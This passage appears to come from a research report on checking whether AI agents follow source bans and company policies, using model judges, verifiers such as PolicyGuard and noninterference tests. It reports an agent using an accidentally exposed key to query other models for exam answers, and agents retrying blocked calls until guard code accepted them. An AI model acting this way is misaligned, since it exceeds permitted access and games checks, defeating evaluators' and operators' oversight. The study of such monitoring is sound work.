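When a model recalls an answer from training, the program has no lookup call to check. Mohl and colleagues give an example from CVE-Bench in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to break into a website. It stated that the secret key in the site's software "is known to be 'Dtale'" and used that key successfully, although neither the task nor any tool output had mentioned it. The human grader and both model judges were unsure whether this was a leak or a fair use of public knowledge.

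Tu and colleagues forbid agents from reconstructing the results from memory and require them to disclose any recollection they notice. Agents disclosed a recollection in their reports in 42% of scored runs, and recognised the source paper in 42 runs. These disclosures had no detectable relationship with scores. They are also the only evidence of recall, and a model may use something it learned in training without reporting it.

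A model can sometimes answer most of a benchmark from memory. Sugiura and colleagues also ran every model without tools, and Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8%, against 96.4% with a terminal and the web. Barring this model from every source would hardly affect its answers, so a correct answer is almost no evidence of where it looked. GLM 5.3 Flash depends much more on its sources, scoring 57.7% without tools and 87.6% with them. Running the questions without tools first is an easy way to find those that a model can answer from memory.

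Questions about recent facts reduce the problem because the model can't have learned the answers in training. One question in *JFinBench* depends on accounting rules that changed in March 2026, after Fable 5's training data reportedly ended in January. Fable 5 failed it in all three runs without tools, but with web access it found the current rules and answered correctly in all three. Developers reported when training data ended for only three of the 12 models, however. Five of the other nine came out in September or October, after the last of the exams, and could have been trained on the answers. Later models may also learn these facts in training, so the benchmark needs new questions for each generation.

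Tests based on unpublished facts stay useful for longer. Tu and colleagues added 16 tasks based on unpublished laboratory results, and 12 of the 13 agents still ranked the candidates better than chance. The agents couldn't have recalled the results, but they could have used general knowledge of chemistry and biology, as intended. Such experiments are expensive, and 16 tasks were too few to detect a difference between any two agents.

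The third option is to alter the facts so that each source gives a different answer. Naik and colleagues instead made each fact available from only one kind of source, but their documents come from Wikipedia, which most models have probably seen in training. Suppose the film database gives Spielberg's birthplace as Dayton, the forbidden documents give it as Columbus, and the model remembers Cincinnati. The agent's answer then indicates where it came from, and an agent that answers "Columbus" without a document search in its trace must have got it some other way.

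Altered facts have drawbacks too. An agent may notice that "Dayton" contradicts what it remembers and reject the database as faulty, which would be sensible behaviour outside a test. The designer also has to change every related record to match. Invented people and companies avoid the conflict with memory but make the questions less like real work.

Another model's memory can also serve as a source. In early experiments excluded from their results, Sugiura and colleagues accidentally left the agents a key to a service for calling other models. On a tax question with a missing diagram, Gemini 3.8 Flash used the key to make 59 calls to such services, asking other models to solve the problem and identify the past or practice exam it came from. The instructions didn't explicitly prohibit this.

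### Testing influence by changing the content

To test for influence in run C, an experimenter would save the trace up to the web search, replace "Cincinnati" in the snippet with "Columbus", and let the agent continue from there. Restarting the run would be less informative, because the agent might choose a different search and never see the snippet.

One rerun isn't enough, because agents vary from run to run. Suppose the agent answers "Cincinnati" in 90% of runs with the original snippet. The chance that exactly one of two such runs gives that answer is

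$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18.$$

If the snippet has no effect, an experimenter who runs the agent once with each snippet and treats any difference as proof of influence will therefore be wrong at least 18% of the time. The solution is to repeat each version. The table gives invented results for 20 runs each with the original snippet, the altered snippet and the snippet removed. The film database returns "Cincinnati" in every run.

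| Snippet | "Cincinnati" | "Columbus" | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Altered to "Columbus" | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Removed | 17 | 0 | 3 |

With the altered snippet, the share of "Cincinnati" answers falls from 90% to 55%, though the 95% confidence interval for this drop is wide, at about 7 to 57 percentage points. The "Columbus" answers are stronger evidence because, if the snippet had no effect, a split as uneven as 8 to 0 would occur in only about 0.3% of such experiments (by Fisher's exact test). An incorrect fact works well as a marker because the agent has little other reason to give it.

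Removing the snippet makes almost no difference, since the agent can usually get the birthplace from the database or from memory. An experimenter who only removed the snippet would have concluded that it had no influence, but removal shows only whether the agent needs it. Altering the snippet shows whether the agent relies on it when it is there.

Even with many runs, the test can't establish why the agent gave its answer in the original run, because it measures only how the agent tends to behave from that point in the trace. The altered snippet also contradicts the database, so the agent may check more carefully than it did when the two agreed. The test would then underestimate the original snippet's influence.

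Small influences are expensive to detect. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, then detecting a difference $\delta$ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each version. In repeated runs of GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort, Tu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.150 on the same task. Detecting an effect of 0.053, the difference between their flagged and unflagged runs, would take about 126 runs of each version. At their estimate of $66 per run, this would cost about $16,600 for a single task, nearly as much as the $17,100 they estimate for all 1,300 public runs. An effect of 0.2 would take only nine runs of each version.

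Comparing flagged and unflagged runs needs no new runs, but it leaves the effect of exposure ambiguous because agents weren't exposed at random. An agent that searches more thoroughly is more likely to come across the source paper, and may also produce a better ranking for other reasons. Changing only the content removes this ambiguity.

### Why one trace isn't enough

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines a computer security property called noninterference. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can observe. Goguen and Meseguer were concerned with secrecy, such as whether someone without clearance could learn anything about what users with clearance were doing.

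For an agent, the forbidden content takes the place of the first group and the answer takes the place of what the second group observes. Let $x$ be everything else that the agent receives, and $A(k, x)$ its answer when the forbidden content is $k$. For an agent without randomness, noninterference requires that

$$A(k, x) = A(k', x) \quad \text{for all } k, k' \text{ and } x.$$

Real agents vary between runs, so the requirement has to apply to probabilities. For every possible answer $a$,

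$$P(A = a \mid k, x) = P(A = a \mid k', x).$$

A trace contains only one of these two versions of the forbidden content. One agent could always copy the snippet, while another always ignores it and reports what the database gives. If both search the web, look up Spielberg in the database and answer "Cincinnati" in run C, their traces are identical, even though the snippet determines only the first agent's answer. A program that reads only the trace must give both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them, and neither a better program nor a more detailed log of calls would fix this.

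Clarkson and Schneider (2010) give the general theory in *Hyperproperties*. An ordinary property, such as the safety property "never consult X", is a set of traces, and a run satisfies it if its trace is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. It applies to the set of a system's possible runs, so a single run can't satisfy or violate it. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, and so is a requirement on the average response time over all runs.

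A few traces are enough to refute some hyperproperties. If an agent had no randomness, two runs with the same $x$, different forbidden content and different answers would prove interference. Clarkson and Schneider call this 2-safety, because the "bad thing" is a pair of traces instead of one. With a real agent, the two answers might differ by chance. A finite number of runs can show that interference is very likely, as in the example with 20 runs of each version, but can't prove it.

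Showing that there was no influence is even harder, because the equation covers every possible version of the forbidden content and an experimenter can try only a few. For example, a test that changes only a birthplace could miss the influence on an agent that ignores a false birthplace but follows a false release date.

It is easier to keep the forbidden content from reaching the agent. A harness can search each tool output for the strings in $K(q)$ before the agent sees it, and delete any search result that contains one. The detector in *Science Prediction Universe* could work this way, since it needs only the tool's output and a list of identifiers. Such a filter would have removed the identifiers behind the 110 flags, but it would still let through a page that quotes a paper's results without naming the paper.

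## Policies that a record of calls cannot settle

Even a complete trace may not show whether forbidden content influenced an answer. Many ordinary company policies are similarly hard to check, because they depend on whether something counts as "necessary", "advice" or "valid consent", which tool calls don't record. To check such a policy with a program, someone has to replace it with a proxy, a rule that the program can decide. Applying the proxy sometimes gives a different result from applying the policy itself.

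### What the program lacks

Suppose a clinic has an assistant that answers patients' questions about invoices. It can open patient records, search a research archive and send records to insurers. The table lists four policies. For each, it gives the closest rule a program could check and an example of each way the rule and the policy can disagree.

| What is missing | Policy | Closest rule | Rule flags, policy allows | Rule passes, policy forbids |
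|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definite meaning | Open records only when necessary | Open at most one record per question | A couple asks about a joint invoice, and the agent opens both records | The invoice already has the answer, and the agent opens a record anyway |
| The purpose | Use records only for billing | Open a record only while the patient has an open billing request | A patient asks about a bill before staff have registered the request | With a request open, the agent uses the diagnosis to advertise a check-up |
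| The meaning of free text | Don't give medical advice | The reply contains no drug name or dose | "Your invoice lists ibuprofen 400 mg" | "I'd skip tonight's tablet" |
| A fact outside the trace | Send records to insurers only with valid consent | A consent form from the past year is on file | The patient signed on paper this morning, and nobody has scanned the form | The patient withdrew consent by phone, and nobody recorded it |

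The clinic can make "necessary" more definite by listing the kinds of question that need a record, such as a dispute over a treatment date. Each question then needs a label for its kind. A condition such as "related to medical matters" has to be defined and labeled in the same way. A benchmark's builders can add the labels in advance, but in a live service a model has to classify each question as it arrives. Once the label is fixed, the check on calls is still deterministic, though a wrong label leads to a wrong verdict.

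A rule about purpose limits how the agent uses information after reading it. The call `open_record("patient 12")` looks the same whether the diagnosis goes into a reply about an invoice or into an advertisement. A clinic can require a billing request number with every such call, but the number alone proves little because the agent supplies it. Staff can also compare a sample of the requests with the replies.

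The trace includes the agent's reply, so it contains all the evidence needed to check a rule about medical advice. But advice can be worded in any way, which is why Kekatos and colleagues class such rules as content-semantic. The alternatives to checking them with a word list are a person or a model judge, like the one that audited *JFinBench* for leaked answers.

If a patient withdraws consent in an unrecorded phone call, neither a program nor a judge can tell from the trace. The clinic has to record the withdrawal, for instance in a register of consents, or ask the patient. With a register, a program can check consent by looking it up, but the result may be wrong if the register is out of date.

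### PolicyGuard

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) puts a second language model, the verifier, between an agent and its tools. Whenever the agent proposes a call that would change data, the verifier reads the written policy, the conversation, the earlier tool results and the proposed call. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent a short message with the next step, such as asking whether the customer wants insurance. Read-only calls skip the verifier, so PolicyGuard in this form couldn't enforce a rule that forbids a source.

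To justify the design, Kang and colleagues divided τ²-bench's airline policy into 43 requirements and found that 29 depend on more than the arguments of the proposed call. But a program that reads the whole trace can decide some of these. They label ten of the 29 as needing only the result of a lookup, such as whether a booking is basic economy. The other 19 involve the dialogue, but the program can also check at least one of those, a rule that the agent make one tool call at a time. So the program cannot decide at most 18 of the 43 requirements (42%).

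Kang and colleagues compared ToolGuard's generated code with two verifiers. One verifier had only the policy text, and the other had a checklist for each tool, which a model had written from the policy. The table gives the share of 50 airline tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts. The verifier and the agent always used the same model.

| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | Verifier with policy text | Verifier with policy text and checklist |
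|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 50% | 60% |

With the checklist, all three agents correctly refused in every attempt at the 24 tasks that call for a refusal. On the 26 tasks that require a change, the combined difference from having no check could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The verifier also helped less outside the airline domain, raising the number of tasks completed in all four attempts by one out of 114 in retail and one out of 114 in telecom. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own proposed airline calls with the same policy and checklist, it reached 50%, so a separate verifier seems to add something beyond self-review.

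Removing the dialogue had a much larger effect. Kang and colleagues gave the verifier with policy text only the calls and their results, without the messages between customer and agent. On tasks that require a change, success fell from 26.0% of runs to none of 104, because the verifier could not determine whether the customer had agreed to the change. Correct refusals rose from 95.8% to 99.0%, as expected when a verifier blocks almost everything.

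Even with the dialogue, this verifier did more harm than good on legitimate changes. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a follow-up, reports that the same agent succeeded in 43.3% of these runs without a verifier. The checklist version reached 44.2%.

A short derivation in *POLICYGUARD* explains why the history matters. Let $A$ be the proposed call, $H$ the dialogue and earlier tool results, and $Y$ a variable that is 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 otherwise. Write $p(H,A)$ for the probability that $Y = 1$ given both. If a checker sees only the call and returns a score $g(A)$, its smallest possible mean squared error is

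$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - g(A))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid A)\big].$$

The second term is the extra error from ignoring the history. A booking call made after the customer has said "yes" can be identical to one made without asking, so a checker that is given only the call must be wrong about one of them. The first term is the error that remains even if the checker reads all of $H$. An unrecorded withdrawal of consent adds to this error, which a better model can't reduce.

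Removing the policy text from the checklist version had a smaller effect. Success on tasks that require a change fell from 44.2% to 28.8%, and the verifier blocked 60.1% of proposed changes, up from 44.1%. Every refusal was still correct. However, Kang and colleagues also changed the instructions for this test so that a single unmet checklist item forced a block, which may explain part of the drop.

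The accuracy of individual verdicts is less clear. Across the three agents, the checklist verifier blocked 35 of 37 proposed changes on tasks that call for a refusal and 352 of 784 on tasks that require a change. Kang and colleagues labelled each call by its task, so a block on a task that requires a change counts as an error even if the agent hadn't yet asked for confirmation.

They also read selected cases. The verifier allowed two changes on refusal tasks, and both were invalid. In one case it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card covered a fare difference, and in the other it accepted a flight that didn't exist. The airline's software looked up the facts and rejected both calls, and a program could have done the same lookup beforehand.

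The opposite error was reading the rules too literally. The policy requires an explicit "yes" before a change, and a customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead". The Gemini verifier blocked the change because the reply wasn't the single word "yes". The agent completed this task in one of four attempts with the verifier and in all four without it.

A verifier that reads the dialogue can also be misled by it. When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the number of refusal tasks that GPT-5.4 handled correctly in every attempt fell from 24 to 21, still above the 18 it handled without a verifier. The verifier's checks added 13 seconds to the average task, whereas the *NOMOS* rules need no model at run time.

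### How well judges agree with people

Since PolicyGuard's results mainly measure task success, other studies are better evidence of whether a model judge recognises a violation. They often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

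On 207 cases with an agreed human label, the judge in *PROBE* reported 159 violations, while the two annotators found 42. The judge was wrong on most of these cases, although it had been fairly consistent in an earlier test, where repeated calls agreed on more than 90% of labels.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests a judge of confidentiality and authorisation breaches on 855 cases from agents with long-term memory. *CI-Work* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether an office agent's final action used sensitive information, and compares its verdicts with the majority view of three people. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) uses a committee of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and compares its verdicts with a human baseline on 30 runs of the ClawsBench benchmark.

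| Study | What the judge looked for | Agreement | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PROBE* | Breaches of four booking policies | 39.6% | 121 | 4 |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | Breaches of confidentiality | 88.8% | 95 | 1 |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | Breaches of authorisation | 95.9% | 26 | 9 |
| *CI-Work* | Use of sensitive information | 88.0% | 5 | 38 |
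| *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* | Policy violations | 80.0% | 2 | 4 |

(The agreement figures for *Remembering More, Risking More* and the false positives and false negatives for ClawsBench follow from the published counts.)

When violations are rare, a judge can agree with people on most runs and still be useless. On ClawsBench, the committee matched the human baseline on 24 of the 30 runs (80%) but found only one of the five violations that people had found. A judge that never reported a violation would have matched on 25. The committee's kappa was only 0.14 because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

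Im's labels for policy compliance show a similar pattern. A judge based on GPT-4.1 mini matched the labels in 67.2% of cases, slightly less than the 68.8% that would match if every run were called compliant. Adding the policy document to its prompt made almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the document, matched only 46.0% because it marked many compliant runs as violations.

The judges in *PROBE* and *Remembering More, Risking More* erred mostly by reporting violations that hadn't happened, while the judges for *CI-Work* and ClawsBench erred mostly by missing real ones. An operator therefore can't assume that a judge's mistakes will be false alarms.

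In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled 200 instances from coding agents. Model judges agreed strongly with the annotators on which files the agents had read, but struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions over a long log. An operator may not need a model judge for file reads, since a program can usually check them if the log is complete.

Judges can also do well on free text when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a judge checked one chatbot response at a time for one possible violation. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (88.9%). In *AgentCollabBench* (2026), two people who saw one message and one constraint agreed on 89.3% of 75 cases. Im's annotators, who compared whole conversations with a whole policy document, agreed less often. The tasks differ in other ways,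 but the results suggest that it is better to ask a judge about one clause at a time.

### Dividing a policy between a program and a judge

Several systems, including *PROBE* during training, already use a program for some decisions and a model for others. *AgentCollabBench* separates its two deterministic measures from two that need a judge, and reports human agreement for the judged ones.

PolicyGuide, the successor to PolicyGuard, uses both a model's judgment and ordinary code in each decision. A model first turns the policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and asking for confirmation. Each time the customer sends a message, a verifier model judges which steps are complete. It accepts facts about eligibility only from tool results, and consent only from the customer's messages. Ordinary code stores the position in the graph and works out which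 changes the agent may make.

With GPT-5.4, the agent completed 61.4% of telecom tasks in all four attempts under PolicyGuide, compared with 20.2% under PolicyGuard. Telecom policies contain many troubleshooting steps in which the agent changes nothing, and PolicyGuard's verifier never runs during these. But PolicyGuide's control is weaker in one respect, because after it stops one unauthorised change, it lets further ones through until the customer's next message.

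The clinic could divide its own policy in a similar way. Suppose the policy has four clauses:

1. Never search the research archive.
2. Open patient records only for billing.
3. Don't give medical advice.
4. Send a record to an insurer only with valid consent.

A patient writes that the insurer has rejected an invoice, asks the agent to send the insurer the record, and also asks whether to keep taking some tablets. The agent makes four tool calls.

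| Call | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_invoice("A-31")` | The invoice, marked as rejected |
| 2 | `open_record("patient 12")` | The record |
| 3 | `get_consent("patient 12")` | A form from May, signed by the patient's daughter |
| 4 | `send_to_insurer("patient 12")` | Sent |

It then replies, "I've sent your record. You can stop the tablets once you feel better."

| Clause | What the program finds | What a model or person adds | Verdict | Decided by |
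|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Archive | No call reached the archive | Nothing | Pass | Program |
| 2. Billing | The patient has an open billing request | A model reads the dialogue and reply, and finds that the agent used the record only for the invoice | Pass | Model |
| 3. Advice | The reply contains no drug name or dose | A model flags the sentence about the tablets, and a nurse agrees | Violation | Person |
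| 4. Consent | A form is on file, but the patient didn't sign it | Staff haven't yet confirmed that the daughter may sign | Undetermined | Nobody yet |

The whole run is a violation because of clause 3. If the agent had left out the advice, the run would be undetermined until staff had checked the daughter's authority. It would pass only if all four clauses passed.

The last column helps a reader decide how much to trust each verdict. A reader can check the verdict on clause 1 by inspecting the four calls, but checking clause 2 requires reading the conversation, and the reader may reasonably disagree with the model. A single compliance rate for the whole policy would hide this difference, so the clinic should publish a rate for each clause and state who or what judged compliance.

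Staff should also review some of the runs that the judge passed. In *CI-Work*, only five of the judge's 43 errors were in cases it had flagged.

The clinic can use such a review to correct the judge's violation rate. Let $f$ be the share of cases that the judge flags, $\alpha$ the share of compliant cases that it wrongly flags, and $\rho$ the share of real violations that it catches. The estimated true violation rate is

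$$\hat{v} = \frac{f - \alpha}{\rho - \alpha}.$$

For confidentiality breaches, the judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* has an $\alpha$ of 12.0% and a $\rho$ of 98.4%. If it flagged 15% of new cases, the estimated rate of real breaches would be 3.5%.

This correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, but in *Remembering More, Risking More* they varied widely. For violations of any kind, the judge raised 58 false alarms in 252 cases from a simulated university registrar, but only two in 186 cases based on Enron's emails. The clinic would therefore need labels from its own runs. The correction also adjusts only the overall rate, and can't show which flagged runs contained a real breach.

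### Whether to rewrite the policy

Another approach is to rewrite the policy so that a program can decide more of it. Im recommends converting each clause into a test on events in the trace and separating out whatever remains open to interpretation. Ravindran and Deochake favour explicit rules because anyone can inspect how a decision followed from the facts. Neither paper claims that every policy can become code.

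Those who favor rewriting such policies base their case partly on the poor record of judges such as *PROBE*'s. Rewriting a policy also forces its owner to settle questions on which readers would otherwise disagree, such as whether one "yes" approves three changes.

Kang and colleagues defend using a model, but they provide some of the best evidence for adding structure. They ran PolicyGuide with and without its graph, using the same verifier model both times. With the graph, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 52.0% to 62.0% for the airline, from 57.5% to 72.5% on a set of retail tasks, and from 35.0% to 67.5% on a set of telecom tasks. The verifier had the original policy text in both versions, so this supports adding a structured version of a policy more than replacing the text with one.

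In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang and colleagues argue against relying on rewritten rules alone, because a program can apply its rules perfectly even if those rules miss part of the policy. They compared their generated airline checklist with the source policy by hand. Of the policy's 43 requirements, the checklist stated 34 exactly and eight partially, and omitted the ban on changing cabin after the customer has flown part of the trip. It also gave a free baggage allowance as three bags instead of four. Five of its 48 items were stricter than the policy.

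Kang and colleagues also have some evidence that agents satisfy the letter of a coded rule. On tasks that called for a change, they measured how often agents had skipped a required lookup when a change went through.

| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.8% | 38.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | 35.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5% | 22.2% | 15.9% |

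For every agent, the share of changes with a skipped lookup was higher with ToolGuard than with no check. Kang and colleagues think that instead of doing the missing lookup, agents retried blocked calls with different arguments until the code accepted one. But ToolGuard let through only about 60 changes per agent across all the airline tasks, compared with about 150 to 180 without it, so the number of changes with a skipped lookup probably fell. The generated guards also blocked more than 70% of proposed changes, so better code might have given the agents less reason to retry.

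Training against a model judge can also reward the wrong behaviour, as *PROBE*'s auditor shows. The judge's reading of a policy is a proxy too, and its errors are harder to list than those of code. The risk of rewarding merely literal compliance with a rule is therefore a reason to compare both programs and model judges with human labels.

Clauses about sources, the order of calls or amounts of money usually lose little when rewritten as a program, and the program's verdict is easier to verify. A ban on medical advice loses most of its content when it becomes a word list, so a judge or a person should check compliance against the original wording. Kang and colleagues say their verifier could work alongside deterministic monitors and human review, so the two sides are closer on this point than they seem.

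A program can only partly check consent from a record of calls, but an operator can make the check easier by changing the procedure instead of the rule. The airline could show the customer each proposed change with a "Confirm" button and record which change the customer accepted. A program could then match every change to its own confirmation without interpreting the word "yes", though the record still wouldn't show whether the customer understood what they were accepting.
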